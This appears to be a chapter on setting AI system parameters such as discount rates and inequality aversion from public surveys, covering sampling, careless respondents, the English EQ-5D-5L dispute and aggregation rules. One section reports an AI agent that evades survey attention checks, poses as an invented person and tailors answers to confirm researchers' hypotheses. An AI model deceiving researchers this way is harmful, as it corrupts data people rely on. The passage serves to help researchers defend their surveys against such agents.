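Surveys have the same problem, though answering a short questionnaire takes less commitment than attending for six weekends. Layard and Oparina drew their respondents from a panel of more than 2.5 million people who had agreed to take surveys for the polling company YouGov. They then weighted the answers by age, sex, region and social grade, so that answers from underrepresented groups counted for more. Like quotas, weights can correct only for features that researchers have measured.

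Age and sex may also have little to do with the parameter in question. In the 2025 carbon study, men had an average δ of 3.1% and women 3.3%. Women's higher η gave them a lower average carbon price, $30 compared with $39 for men. Individuals differed far more, with a most common price of about $1 and a mean of $31. A sample with the right number of women could still give a badly wrong estimate of δ if it had too many patient people of both sexes.

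Organisers can set a quota for values directly, as Climate Assembly UK did with views on climate change. The water company could ask every volunteer how much a burst pipe in fifty years matters, ask a broad sample of residents the same question, and choose a panel whose first answers match the city's. This would bring the 30 members in the example back to about 20. It would work only if the broad sample were representative, and volunteers who guessed the purpose of the question could misreport their views to improve their chances. The panel might still be atypical in other ways, such as how readily its members trust a water company.

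### Who counts for an AI system

Even a flawless sample must be drawn from a particular population. For an AI system, that population could be its users, the nation where it operates, the people it makes decisions about, or everyone it affects.

Users are the natural people to ask about a personal assistant's parameters, but a planning system's users are often its operators. In a welfare office, the users are officials, and the people who may lose their income never use the software.

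A nation has a better claim to be the group consulted, because its citizens pay for public systems and can vote out a government that runs them badly. But borders matter less to companies that sell the same system in many countries. By the 2024 carbon study's conversion, the average Briton gives wellbeing in 50 years about 77% of the weight of wellbeing today, while the average Indian gives it about 25%. These numbers are shaky, but a developer who took δ from British respondents and sold the system in India could be giving wellbeing in 50 years about three times the weight the average Indian would. A national sample also leaves out many of the people harmed when a system's decisions affect other countries, as energy planning does through its emissions.

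The people a system makes decisions about have the most to lose, but they may be a small minority of a national sample. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, show how this can affect the average response. They asked Americans whether a public servant or an AI program should decide welfare applications. The program was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more applicants. Participants rated 36 combinations from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

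People answering for themselves would accept, on average, about 2.4 percentage points of extra errors for each week saved. Claimants, who made up 21% of this group, rated the AI program 5.9 points lower than non-claimants did. Because claimants were a minority, the overall average was about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points above the claimants'. Making a sample more representative of the country moves its average closer to the views of people the system will never assess.

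A gap of six points out of 100 is modest, but another of the experiments found a larger difference in what people valued. 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants cared about errors to a similar degree, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. This is surprising at first, because claimants are the ones who wait for the money, but they are also the ones who would be refused it.

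People who are not claimants may misjudge claimants' views on AI. In a British experiment with 1,462 people, researchers asked some participants to answer as the other group would and paid them for accurate guesses. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' acceptance of AI by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses about non-claimants showed no clear bias. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, or who knew a claimant, were not clearly better at guessing claimants' answers. In the first American study, however, both groups misjudged each other.

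These experiments show that a designer should recruit enough affected people that their answers can be reported separately, as the British study did by making nearly half its sample claimants. The experiments measured a trade-off between speed and errors, so they don't show how claimants would set a discount rate or a level of inequality aversion.

Still, the affected group should not decide alone. For inequality aversion, everyone whose gains and losses the system compares has an interest in the number, so the sample should include people on both sides of the comparison. The two sides can disagree, as in the Finnish survey, where the poorest were far more likely than the richest to support transfers. A company that surveys only its shareholders, or only the households first in line for repairs, has chosen the wrong population.

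### People who cannot answer

The people a discount rate affects most can't be in any sample, because they haven't been born. Those who want them represented have proposed several kinds of proxy.

Young people are the easiest to recruit, since they will live to see more of the future than anyone else now alive. The 2025 carbon study gives some reason to doubt that they would choose a different δ. Average δ was the same at every age from 15 to 65 and rose only among older people. Younger respondents' parameters implied higher carbon prices because their η was lower. A quota for young people would bring in people who will bear more of the consequences, but it might not make a panel more patient.

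Another proposal is to have living people play the part of future ones. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, workshop organisers in 2015 asked some residents to discuss local plans as if they were living there in 2060. This can draw attention to effects that people usually overlook, but the British welfare experiment suggests that participants may misjudge what future residents would want. People in that experiment misjudged the wishes of claimants in their own country, even when they were paid to get them right. The researchers could detect that error by asking the claimants, but no one can now ask the residents of 2060.

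Governments can also appoint an official. A 2015 law in Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews how public bodies plan for the long term and makes recommendations, but can't overrule them. Such an official has time to study the evidence and a duty to speak up for future generations, but depends on people alive today for her powers and budget. Israel's parliament, for example, set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one term.

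Using any of these proxies means deciding how much influence future people's interests should have over people who must pay now, and better predictions of what future people will want can't settle that. It is fairly safe to assume that people in 2126 would want their wellbeing to count in full. Whoever decides the number of proxies, though, in effect chooses the discount rate. Imagine a panel of 30 residents, ten of whom want a δ of 0, ten 1% and ten 2%, so that the median is 1%. If the organisers add nine proxies for future people, who all choose 0, the median stays at 1%. If they add eleven, it falls to 0, and wellbeing a century from now counts almost three times as much as at 1%.

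Population is not a workable guide to how many seats proxies for future people should get. If humanity survives for long, future people will greatly outnumber the living, so proportional representation would give their proxies nearly every seat. But giving future people no proxies would treat their exclusion as if they had consented to it.

A planner can avoid some of this by limiting which decisions depend on the discount rate. Nordhaus mentioned the principle that each generation should leave at least as much capital as it inherited. Following this principle, a water company could set a fixed requirement that its network be in no worse condition in fifty years than it is today, and use the discount rate only to choose among plans that meet it. The company wouldn't have to guess what residents in 2076 would say about δ, but today's residents would still have to agree to pay for the pipes.

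## What to do about respondents who do not engage

Even a representative sample of residents won't help the water company if many of them click through its questions without thinking. A disengaged respondent answers without the effort the question needs, so the answer doesn't show what they value. Questions about discount rates and inequality are likely to produce such answers, because they are hard and unfamiliar and respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly.

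### Signs of low effort

Researchers running an online survey can't observe effort directly, so they look for signs of low effort in the answers and completion times. Some people give the same reply to every question, or always pick one end or the middle of the scale. Some finish faster than anyone could read the questions. Others contradict themselves, for example by accepting a transfer to a poorer person that loses 75% of the money and rejecting the same transfer when it loses only 50%.

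All of these signs can mislead. A resident who answers "0%" to ten questions about pure time preference (δ) may be ticking the first box, or may agree with Stern that wellbeing counts equally whenever it occurs. A quarter of the economists who gave Drupp and colleagues a value for δ chose zero. Response time is also ambiguous, because someone who answers quickly may have made up her mind years ago, and someone who takes an hour may have taken a break. Contradictions are better evidence of disengagement, but Boerstler and colleagues found that people also depart from their usual answers on hard cases, and take longer when they do.

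Confused respondents can look careless, as did the people in Layard and Oparina's survey who couldn't make sense of the question and valued every step equally.

### What careless answers do to a mean and a median

Suppose the water company asks residents a leaky bucket question and works out each person's elasticity of marginal utility (η). Those who think about it give values spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5. The answer scale runs from 0 to 10, and the rest pick a point on it without thinking.

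| Careless residents | Mean η | Median η |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10%, half choosing 0 and half choosing 10 | 1.85 | 1.5 |
| 10%, all choosing the midpoint, 5 | 1.85 | 1.61 |
| 10%, all choosing 10 | 2.35 | 1.61 |
| 30%, all choosing 10 | 4.05 | 1.93 |

With δ at zero and growth at 2%, the thoughtful residents' η of 1.5 gives a discount rate of 3%, so a benefit of $1 million due in 100 years is worth about $52,000 today. If one resident in ten carelessly chooses 10, using the mean η raises the rate to 4.7% and reduces the benefit's present value to about $10,000. Using the median gives a rate of 3.2% and a present value of about $42,000.

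The median moves less than the mean because it depends on how many answers lie above it, not on how far above they lie. It still moves when careless answers fall mostly on one side. Here the midpoint of the scale is higher than any thoughtful answer, so a careless answer at the midpoint shifts the median as much as one at the maximum. Whoever chooses the ends of the scale therefore partly determines how careless residents affect the result.

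Using the median also has a drawback. If a tenth of residents had thought hard and sincerely chosen 10, the median would have given them no more influence than the people who weren't reading.

### Trading years of life for health

There has been a long dispute in English health policy over whether odd answers to one survey came from careless respondents. Like the leaky-bucket exercise, the survey was designed to find the point where a person considers two options equally good, so surveys that set parameters for an AI system probably have similar problems, even though this one didn't cover discounting or inequality.

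The survey concerned the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that describes a person's health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 3,125 possible health states. To calculate QALYs, NICE needs a value set, which gives every state a number on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

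Researchers get these numbers from members of the public with a task called the time trade-off. A participant imagines living for ten years in some state, such as severe pain, and then dying. The interviewer describes a shorter life in full health and changes its length until the participant finds the two lives equally good. If she settles on six years, she would give up four years to avoid the pain, and the state scores 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6.

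Some states seem so bad that respondents would rather die at once than live in them. The interviewer then adds ten healthy years to the start of both lives. If a respondent judges ten healthy years followed by ten in the state to be as good as four healthy years, the state scores (4 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.6. The lowest possible score is −1.

### The dispute over England's survey

*Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2018) used data from face-to-face interviews with 996 people in England. Each person valued ten health states with the time trade-off and chose one state from each of seven pairs. The Department of Health and Social Care then commissioned an independent review.

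In *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*, the reviewers Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo (2020) checked the time trade-off answers for ten signs of trouble. Many of their tests relied on health states that have an obvious order. For example, slight pain alone is better than slight pain with severe anxiety, so the reviewers counted answers as inconsistent if they gave slight pain alone a lower or equal value.

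| What participants did | Share of original sample |
|---|---|
| Gave all ten states the same value | 2.3% |
| Answered only in multiples of five years | 6.3% |
| Valued a milder state below the worst possible one | 28.9% |
| Used fewer than five different values | 30.9% |
| Answered only in whole years | 36.2% |
| Were inconsistent in more than 20% of tasks | 51.8% |
| Valued a milder state no higher than the worst possible one | 66.8% |
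| Were inconsistent at least once | 92.2% |

Between 52% and 94% of participants gave at least one problem answer, depending on which signs the reviewers counted. Devlin and colleagues had excluded 88 people, some for grossly inconsistent answers, but 47% of the 912 they kept were still inconsistent in more than 20% of tasks. In the survey behind NICE's older value set, which used three levels instead of five, 24% were.

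Over half the participants said they had difficulty deciding when the two lives were equally good. Seven of the ten signs of disengagement were less common among these participants than among the rest. For example, they were about 10 percentage points less likely to use fewer than five different values. Hernandez Alava and colleagues think that people who called the task hard took it seriously, while those who rushed through could truthfully say it was easy.

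This is plausible, but a respondent who would never give up a day of life to avoid any illness would also find the task easy and give every state a value of 1. These answers look careless, but they may be the most firmly held in the survey.

In their reply, *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*, Van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues (2020) similarly argued that many of the supposed problems could be real preferences. Someone may agree that a slight mobility problem is worse than full health but be unwilling to give up six months of life, the smallest amount the task allowed, to avoid it. Someone who gives a very bad state the lowest possible score cannot score the worst state any lower. And someone who values length of life so highly that they give the worst state 0.8 has only five values left for all the others.

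Ties matter a great deal to the count. As the table shows, including them more than doubles the share of people who seem to have misjudged a milder state against the worst one, from 28.9% to 66.8%. The reply also compared the new survey with everyone in the old one, instead of only those whose answers the old researchers had kept. By a stricter definition of inconsistency, 75.2% of people in the old survey were inconsistent at least once, compared with 56.7% in the new one. (The old participants valued 12 states with the time trade-off instead of ten, which gave them more chances to slip.)

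Van Hout and colleagues accepted that some answers were mistakes but argued that these didn't bias the averages. Rounding to whole years doesn't shift the average if people round up as often as down. They also compared each answer with their model's prediction and found the errors spread almost evenly above and below it, even among inconsistent answers. This is only modest reassurance, because they had fitted the model to those same answers, and a model fitted to careless and careful answers together tends to fall between the two.

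### A minority at the bottom of the scale

The disagreement is clearest for the mildest states. For a person whose only problem is slight anxiety or depression, the median answer was 0.95, but the mean was 0.853. At least one participant gave this state −0.65, which rates it as much worse than death. Nobody could answer above 1, so mistakes about a state worth 0.95 can be far too low but only slightly too high, and they don't cancel out in the mean.

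Van Hout and colleagues allowed for this by treating answers at the top of the scale as if respondents might have gone higher had the scale let them, and estimated the state's value at 0.922. Hernandez Alava and colleagues objected that no value above 1 is possible, so respondents could not have gone higher, and that the method overvalues mild states.

The choice between the mean answer and the model's value affects patients. A treatment that removes slight anxiety for ten years produces about 1.5 QALYs using the mean answer and 0.8 using the model's value. We can't tell from the statistics which is right, because that depends on whether the people who gave low answers meant them.

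### Careless interviewers

Brouwer, one of four outside experts NICE asked for advice, pointed out in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England* that interviewers had often failed to follow the instructions. The EuroQol Research Foundation, which owns the questionnaire, later tightened its rules, and under those rules it would have kept only 138 of the 998 interviews. Almost 40% of answers were exactly 1, 0.5 or 0, and few people used the part of the task for states worse than death, perhaps because interviewers had explained it badly.

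*Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L* found the same cause on a smaller scale. In its pilot, 14 of 20 people gave illogical ratings, such as scoring moderate problems as better than slight ones. The researchers changed the wording and retrained the interviewers, and the rate fell considerably. They traced almost all the remaining illogical answers to one interviewer, whom they removed. Excluding the participants instead would have penalized them for mistakes in how they were interviewed.

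Brouwer advised NICE to commission a new survey rather than use the 2018 values, though he didn't conclude that those values were wrong. Nobody can observe people's true preferences and compare them with a value set, so he thought the main reason for a new survey was that people would trust the result more.

NICE refused to use the 2018 value set. In its *Position statement*, it told companies to convert answers from the new questionnaire to the older scale, whose values came from interviews in the early 1990s. OHE, a research organisation that one of the value set's authors belonged to, objected that any academic asked to find shortcomings in a study will find some, and that NICE hadn't made clear what the review of the value set was for. This is a fair complaint, particularly since nobody had put the older values through a similar review. But NICE's calculations affect which treatments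 patients get, so it had good reason to want better data.

### The new British survey

The replacement survey tried to prevent careless answers rather than correct them afterwards. *UK valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) planned 1,200 interviews, with about 13 trained interviewers each doing about 100. The earlier survey had used 48 interviewers for fewer respondents.

Participants could choose between a video call and a meeting in person. On video they had to keep their cameras on, so that the interviewer could see whether they were following. Everyone practised on several states first, including one better than death and one worse. They received £50 whatever they answered.

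A weekly report flagged an interview if any of these things happened:

- The interviewer didn't explain the task for states worse than death in the first practice question.
- The first practice question took less than three minutes.
- The ten real tasks took less than five minutes in total.
- The participant valued the worst state at least 0.5 above the state they valued lowest.

If 40% or more of an interviewer's interviews were flagged, the researchers would drop that interviewer's data and retrain the interviewer. If it happened again, they would remove the interviewer from the survey. They set no such rule for participants, because the field has no agreed standard for when one person's answers are bad enough to exclude.

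After the ten tasks, participants saw the states in the order their answers implied and marked any they would reconsider. The researchers left out the marked answers. This respects people's own judgement, but it mostly removes answers from people who were trying. It probably does little about disengagement, since a person who isn't paying attention has no reason to mark anything.

The interviews took place between January and September 2023, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, a professional society for health economists. An independent team checked the data at five points. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey met its quality standards and that 1,102 of the 1,200 interviews took place by video.

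NICE has adopted the result, confirming the change in an interim methods statement on 27 August 2026, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the drug industry's trade body. NICE reported during its consultation that the new values raised the cost per QALY of medicines that don't lengthen life by an average of 59% compared with the older values it had been using. On that average, a medicine that used to cost £20,000 per QALY now costs about £32,000.

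The new values also show how much the earlier fault may have mattered. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) scored the same 7,169 adults with both sets. The average barely changed, from 0.885 with the rejected values to 0.891 with the new ones. But the score for the worst state fell from −0.285 to −0.567, so restoring someone in that state to full health for a year now gains 22% more QALYs.

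The difference is largest for severe states, where Brouwer had found that people seldom used the task properly. This is consistent with the view that poor interviewing distorted the first survey, but doesn't prove it, because the two surveys also differed in their populations, statistical models and dates. A designer who compared only the averages would have concluded that data quality made no difference and missed its effect on the sickest patients.

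### Checks, payment and statistical repair

Most surveys for an AI designer would take place online, where there is no interviewer to train. Researchers often use attention checks, which are questions with a known right answer. For example, a researcher might tell respondents to choose the third option, or ask them to choose between two plans, one of which is better for everybody.

Attention checks can show roughly how many people are guessing. If 10% of people get an obvious two-choice question wrong, about 20% are probably guessing, since half the guessers will be right by luck. But a check shows only whether someone read that question. A resident can follow an instruction to choose the third option and then give no thought to how much her great-grandchildren's wellbeing should count.

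Payment has similar limits. A flat fee attracts some people who would never answer for free, but they receive the same amount however little they think. Researchers can pay for accuracy when a right answer exists, as in the British welfare experiment, where participants guessed how another group had answered. They can't do so for a value judgement without deciding in advance which judgement is correct. They could instead promise to use the answers in a real decision and then show people what changed.

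Statisticians can also keep every answer and estimate how much of the total is noise. Suppose 26% of residents say they would accept a plan that neglects one district to speed up repairs elsewhere. If a fifth of all residents were tossing a coin, they would account for 10 of those 26 percentage points, and only 20% of the attentive residents would really accept the plan. If two fifths were tossing a coin, the figure would be 10%. The correction depends on the share of careless respondents, which nobody observes directly, and it assumes that they choose at random, which is false of people who always tick the first box.

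Devlin and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this idea in their model. They assumed three hidden groups of people who agreed about which health problems were worse, but differed in how low they scored bad states and how erratic their answers were. Hernandez Alava and colleagues found that the model's calculations never settled on stable results, partly because different settings for the three groups fitted the data equally well. Van Hout and colleagues replied that those settings all led to the same predictions, and that other models gave similar values. Rowen and colleagues avoided the dispute by using better interviews and a simpler model without hidden groups.

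Deliberation deals with disengagement more directly. A facilitator can notice when a member of a mini-public stays silent and ask what she thinks. Members who must explain their answers to each other also have a reason to form them. But people willing to give up a weekend are keener than average to begin with, and some may agree with the group to get home sooner. *Experiences administering the EuroQol five-dimension five-level (EQ-5D-5L)*, a study of valuation interviews in Kenya, separates problems with the task from problems with participants. Organisers of a mini-public should do the same, because discussion won't fix a question that makes no sense.

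### Refusing to trade

Some respondents understand a question but reject it, and economists call their replies protest answers. For example, a respondent who won't give up any years of life for better health may think that nobody should. He is as engaged with the question as the philosophers who refused to give Nesje and colleagues a discount rate were with theirs.

Standard attention checks can easily remove people who are strongly averse to inequality. In the last choice in Robson, Asaria and colleagues' survey, one programme gave both rich and poor more health than the other, but more than a quarter of respondents preferred the programme that was worse for both and left a smaller gap. A researcher who used this choice as an attention check and excluded all of these respondents as careless would remove the people most averse to inequality and so underestimate the public's aversion to it.

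Some of these respondents may have been careless or confused, since an explanation changed many people's answers in Cookson and colleagues' experiment. The best way to find out is to ask those who keep their answer after an explanation why they gave it. A reply such as "Nobody should live longer because they are rich" gives a reason, unlike "Don't know, just picked one."

After identifying the protest answers, researchers have to decide how to treat them. Suppose 20 of the water company's 100 residents refuse to accept any loss to the poorest district, and the other 80 give values of η spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5. The median is 1.5 if the company leaves out the 20 and 1.75 if it records them at the top of the scale. Neither median represents the views of the 20, so the company should publish both and say how many people refused.

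### Exclusions that fall unevenly

Removing careless respondents can make a representative sample less representative. Hernandez Alava and colleagues tested which participants were most likely to give problem answers, after allowing for other differences such as age, education and language. People from ethnic minorities were 17 percentage points more likely than others to use fewer than five different values. People whose main language wasn't English were about 6 points more likely to give every state the same value. Disabled people were 8 points less likely to use fewer than five values.

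The pattern doesn't simply follow education. Graduates were 6 percentage points more likely than others to value a very mild health state no higher than the worst one, and men were 7 percentage points more likely than women to answer only in whole years. Each exclusion rule therefore removes a different mix of people, so choosing a rule also changes whose values count.

Suppose a survey has 1,000 respondents, 200 of them from ethnic minorities, and a rule excludes 45% of that group and 28% of everyone else. That leaves 110 people from minorities and 576 others, so the minority share falls from 20% to 16%. The researcher can restore it by giving each of the 110 about 1.3 times the weight of each of the others. But this works only if the 110 who remain have similar views to the 90 who were excluded. If many of the 90 had trouble with the wording or distrusted the interviewer, their views may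 well have been different.

Rowen and colleagues' approach largely avoids this problem. They recruited to quotas and planned to exclude nobody for inconsistency alone. They dropped some interviews because of the interviewer's record, then did more to reach 1,200. An online survey can't copy this exactly, but researchers can set their exclusion rules before they see any answers, report who fails each check, and show how the parameter changes under stricter and looser rules. If η stays near 1.5 under all of these rules, careless answers have little effect on the estimate, but if it ranges from 0.8 to 3, researchers can't tell from the survey what the public's η is.

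### Answers written by AI

All these checks are designed to catch lazy humans, but a bad respondent may now be an AI agent. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completed online surveys on its own. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It kept to an invented identity, remembered its earlier answers and wrote at a level that suited that identity's education. It could also infer the researcher's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it.

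Real participants use chatbots as well. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of people surveyed on a popular research platform had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. It also found that answers written by language models were more alike and more positive than answers written by people. Chatbot use weakens the best method for recognising protest answers, because a person who picked an option at random can now ask a chatbot for a good reason.

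Consistency checks can even make the problem worse by removing people who struggle with a hard question while keeping AI agents that answer it consistently. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses come from AI agents, and a strict check removes half the humans but none of the agents. The agents' share rises from 5% to 9.5%.

The result would also be circular for an AI designer, because a company that surveyed the public to choose its system's inequality aversion could end up with the value a language model gives and believe that it came from the public. Anyone with an interest in the number could use agents to submit answers that raise or lower it. Using the median would limit the effect of a few extreme answers, but not of many moderate ones.

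Researchers can make this harder by inviting people by post at known addresses and talking to them live. Interviewers for both British health surveys could see the person they were questioning. They wanted this for other reasons, but it also makes it much harder for a program to take part. Interviews are slow, and the new survey took nine months to complete 1,200. If that is too slow for the water company, it could survey residents online and interview a random few hundred of them live. A large gap between the two sets of answers would be reason to distrust the online figure, although some of the gap might come from people answering differently when somebody is watching.

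## How to combine answers that differ

Once the water company has answers it trusts, it still has to combine them into one number for its planning system. Suppose half its residents want a discount rate of 1% and half want 7%. The company could average the two rates and use 4%, or it could average the weights that residents give to a benefit at a particular date. Over 100 years, these methods give very different results.

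| What the company averages | Weight of a benefit in 100 years | Equivalent discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| The rates | 0.020 | 4% |
| The weights | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| What £1 today is worth in 100 years | 0.0023 | 6.3% |

A benefit in 100 years has a weight of 0.370 at 1% and 0.001 at 7%, so the impatient residents add almost nothing to the average weight. The last row expresses the same judgements as the amount in 100 years that is worth £1 today. That amount is £2.70 for a patient resident and £868 for an impatient one, so the impatient residents dominate the average. All three rows are plain averages of the same answers, and the company has no reason, based on the answers alone, to prefer one of them.

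### Weitzman's falling discount rate

When a planner averages the weights that people give to a future benefit, the resulting discount rate depends on how far ahead the benefit lies. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, calculate that an even split between 1% and 7% gives a rate of 4.0% for a benefit next year, 2.8% at 30 years, 1.7% at 100 and 1.2% at 400. The weights given by the most impatient people shrink fastest, so the rate falls towards the lowest one that anybody chose. The rate falls less when people disagree less. A split between 3% and 5% gives 3.6% at 100 years.

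In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) applied this method to the answers of 2,160 economists, whom he had asked by email what interest rate, after inflation, governments should use to discount the costs and benefits of projects against climate change. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27% and averaged about 4%. They closely followed a gamma distribution, which gives a simple formula for the average weight. With Freeman and Groom's estimate of the distribution, the rate falls from 4.00% at one year to 3.29% at 30, 2.41% at 100 and 1.27% at 400. The group's rate declines even if every economist believes in a constant rate. By 2014 Britain, France, Norway and Denmark recommended declining rates, and Freeman and Groom call Weitzman's survey highly influential in that policy.

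This method gives the lowest answers far more influence than the rest. If 99 residents choose 7% and one chooses 0%, that one resident supplies 90% of the average weight at 100 years, however carefully she answered. Negative answers have even more influence. Freeman and Groom fitted their curve only to the positive answers. If they had averaged the weights from all 2,160 answers directly, a single answer of −3% would have made a benefit in 400 years count more than 70 times as much as one today.

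### Forecasts and values

Averaging weights makes most sense when the discount rate is an unknown fact. If a government knew that interest rates would be either 1% or 7% for the next century, with equal odds, the expected weight of a benefit in 100 years would be 0.185. When people disagree about values, no later event will show which of them was right, so the average is a compromise, and whoever uses it has to explain why it is fair.

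That explanation is hard to give. Gollier (2014), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, finds that no social preference of the standard kind supports Weitzman's rule in general. Freeman and Groom mention a model in which people who disagree trade with one another, and it supports the rule under special conditions. The impatient consume more early on and the patient do most of the later consuming, so the patient largely determine the long-run rate. But the water company's residents can't make that trade, because they all share one network of pipes.

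However, Freeman and Groom show that Weitzman's calculation is even less suitable for combining forecasts than for combining value judgments. If all the economists were forecasting the same future interest rate, averaging would cancel some of their errors, and a planner should worry only about the error left in the average. Even if their opinions overlapped so much that they were only as informative as 12 independent forecasts, the discount rate at 400 years would be about 2.9%, and the damage from a ton of carbon would be $5.35. Weitzman's method gives 1.27% and $15.93. The economists could have read his question as asking for either a forecast or a value judgment, because it asked for an "interest rate" but concerned climate change, which many economists treat as an ethical matter.

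A designer can avoid this ambiguity by asking about each part of the discount rate separately. They can then average the forecasts of growth, and this average improves as more people contribute. For pure time preference (δ) and the elasticity of marginal utility (η), surveying more people measures the disagreement more accurately but doesn't reduce it.

### One set of answers, many carbon prices

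Dong and colleagues converted survey answers from 76 countries into values of δ and η, and their carbon price studies show how much the rule for combining answers matters. In the 2024 study, they calculated a price for each country and averaged the prices, which gave $15.4 per tonne of carbon. Weighting the countries by population reduced this to $12.2, because people in populous countries tended to be more impatient. Averaging everyone's preferences first and then calculating a single price gave $9.3. The price rises faster and faster as δ and η fall, so a few patient countries raise the average of the prices more than they raise a price calculated from average preferences.

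The gaps are much wider in the 2025 study, where Dong and colleagues used answers from individuals.

| Rule | Price per tonne of carbon |
|---|---|
| Average everyone's preferences, then calculate one price | $5.4 |
| Take the median person's price | $7 |
| Average the prices, counting each person equally | $30.5 |
| Average the prices, counting each country equally | $34.0 |
| Average the prices, counting countries by economic output | $43.1 |
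| Average the prices, giving more weight to poorer countries | $55.4 |

The highest price is ten times the lowest, whereas replacing the median economist with the median country in the 2024 study cut the price by only slightly more than half. Even with a perfect sample, a company could get almost any price in this range by changing the formula, so it should choose the formula before it sees the answers.

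### Plans that the group later reverses

Combining discount rates also causes a problem that a single chooser with a constant rate doesn't have. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) illustrates it with a household of two. Constantine multiplies wellbeing by 0.5 for each day of delay, and Patience multiplies it by 0.8. They can each have 10 units of wellbeing today or 15 tomorrow, and together they choose the option with the higher discounted total. Today's option scores 10 + 10 = 20 and waiting scores 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they choose today's.

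If both options move one day into the future, the earlier one scores 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the later one scores 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so the couple plan to wait. When the day comes, they face the original choice again and take the 10. They reverse their plan even though neither of them has changed their mind and neither would reverse a plan when choosing alone.

Jackson and Yariv prove that many ways of combining preferences, not just simple addition, lead a group to reverse its plans. Suppose that everyone in a group has a constant discount rate, at least two of the rates differ, and the group ranks plans with a formula that doesn't change over time. If the formula follows any preference that all members share, and doesn't just copy one member, the group will make plans that it later reverses. To avoid reversals, a fixed formula must reduce the weight of wellbeing by the same proportion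 with each day of delay. A mixture of two different rates can't do this, because the impatient person's share of the weight shrinks as the delay grows.

People run into the same problem when they use their own judgement. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, participants chose payments for other people whose discount factors differed. Three quarters favoured the present in the way the couple do, and fewer than 2% chose consistently over time.

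In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) reply that the group can keep to its plans if its members' shares of influence change over time. Each person's influence has to shrink at that person's own discount rate. After one day, Constantine's influence falls to 0.5 and Patience's to 0.8, and the couple wait as planned. After ten days, Patience has 99% of the influence.

Millner and Heal defend this arrangement for a fixed group of people. They imagine twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada spends hers quickly. A planner who came back ten years later and gave the twins equal influence over what was left would make Bertha pay for Ada's spending. The argument is weaker when the group's members change. If the water company started by giving equal influence to residents who discount at 1% and those who discount at 7%, the patient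 side would have 64% of the influence after ten years and 95% after fifty. By then many of the impatient residents would be people who had never agreed to the arrangement.

### An AI planner that keeps putting things off

An AI system that serves several people can have the same problem. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that runs a hotel for two owners. Each owner earns $3 million a year. If they expand the hotel, each loses $1 million in the year of construction and earns $6 million a year afterwards. Alice's yearly discount factor is 2/3, so she wants to expand now. Bob's is 1/3, so he never wants to.

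| Plan | Alice's score | Bob's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand now | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| Run the hotel for two years, then expand | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| Never expand | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The best total comes from waiting exactly two years. But an agent that recalculated every year with the same formula would always conclude that it should wait two more years, so it would never expand.

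Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves a version of the impossibility result for AI agents and gives the example of an agent that balances play, which it values mostly today, against work, which brings benefits later. Its best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow, which scores 3.20. Working every day scores 3.00, and playing every day scores 1.00. The agent plays today, but tomorrow it makes the same plan again, so it ends up playing every day, the worst of the three options. A water company's system could likewise put off replacing a main year after year, with each year's plan showing the work starting the following year.

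The technical repair takes little extra memory or computation. A planner with a single discount factor needs only the current state of the world, but with several it also has to track how much time has passed. Pitis stores one extra number per objective, which shrinks or grows that objective's influence much as Millner and Heal propose. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a planner with a simple counter can find the best plan efficiently if the discount factors aren't too close together. Leaving out the counter doesn't save computation, because finding the best plan that ignores elapsed time is much harder.

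Adding the counter stops the system from procrastinating, but it also decides whose preferences prevail. In Bahmani and colleagues' method, the system eventually does whatever the most patient person wants, and everyone else's preferences are used only to break ties. Designers who add the counter should tell the system's owners about this effect.

### Medians and votes

The median avoids some of these difficulties. If residents are choosing a single number and each prefers values closer to her own, the median beats any other value in a majority vote. The planner then uses one constant rate, which prevents the reversals caused by mixing rates. The median also limits the effect of exaggerated or careless answers.

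The median also doesn't depend on how the company expresses the answers, if the number of people is odd. This is useful for inequality aversion, where the average can depend on it. Suppose one person has twice another's income, and residents are evenly divided between an η of 1 and an η of 3. A pound for the poorer person is then worth either 2 or 8 times a pound for the richer one, and the average, 5, implies an η of 2.3. Equivalently, a pound for the richer person is worth either 1/2 or 1/8 of a pound for the poorer one, but the average of these implies an η of 1.7. If one more resident chooses 3, the median is 3 either way.

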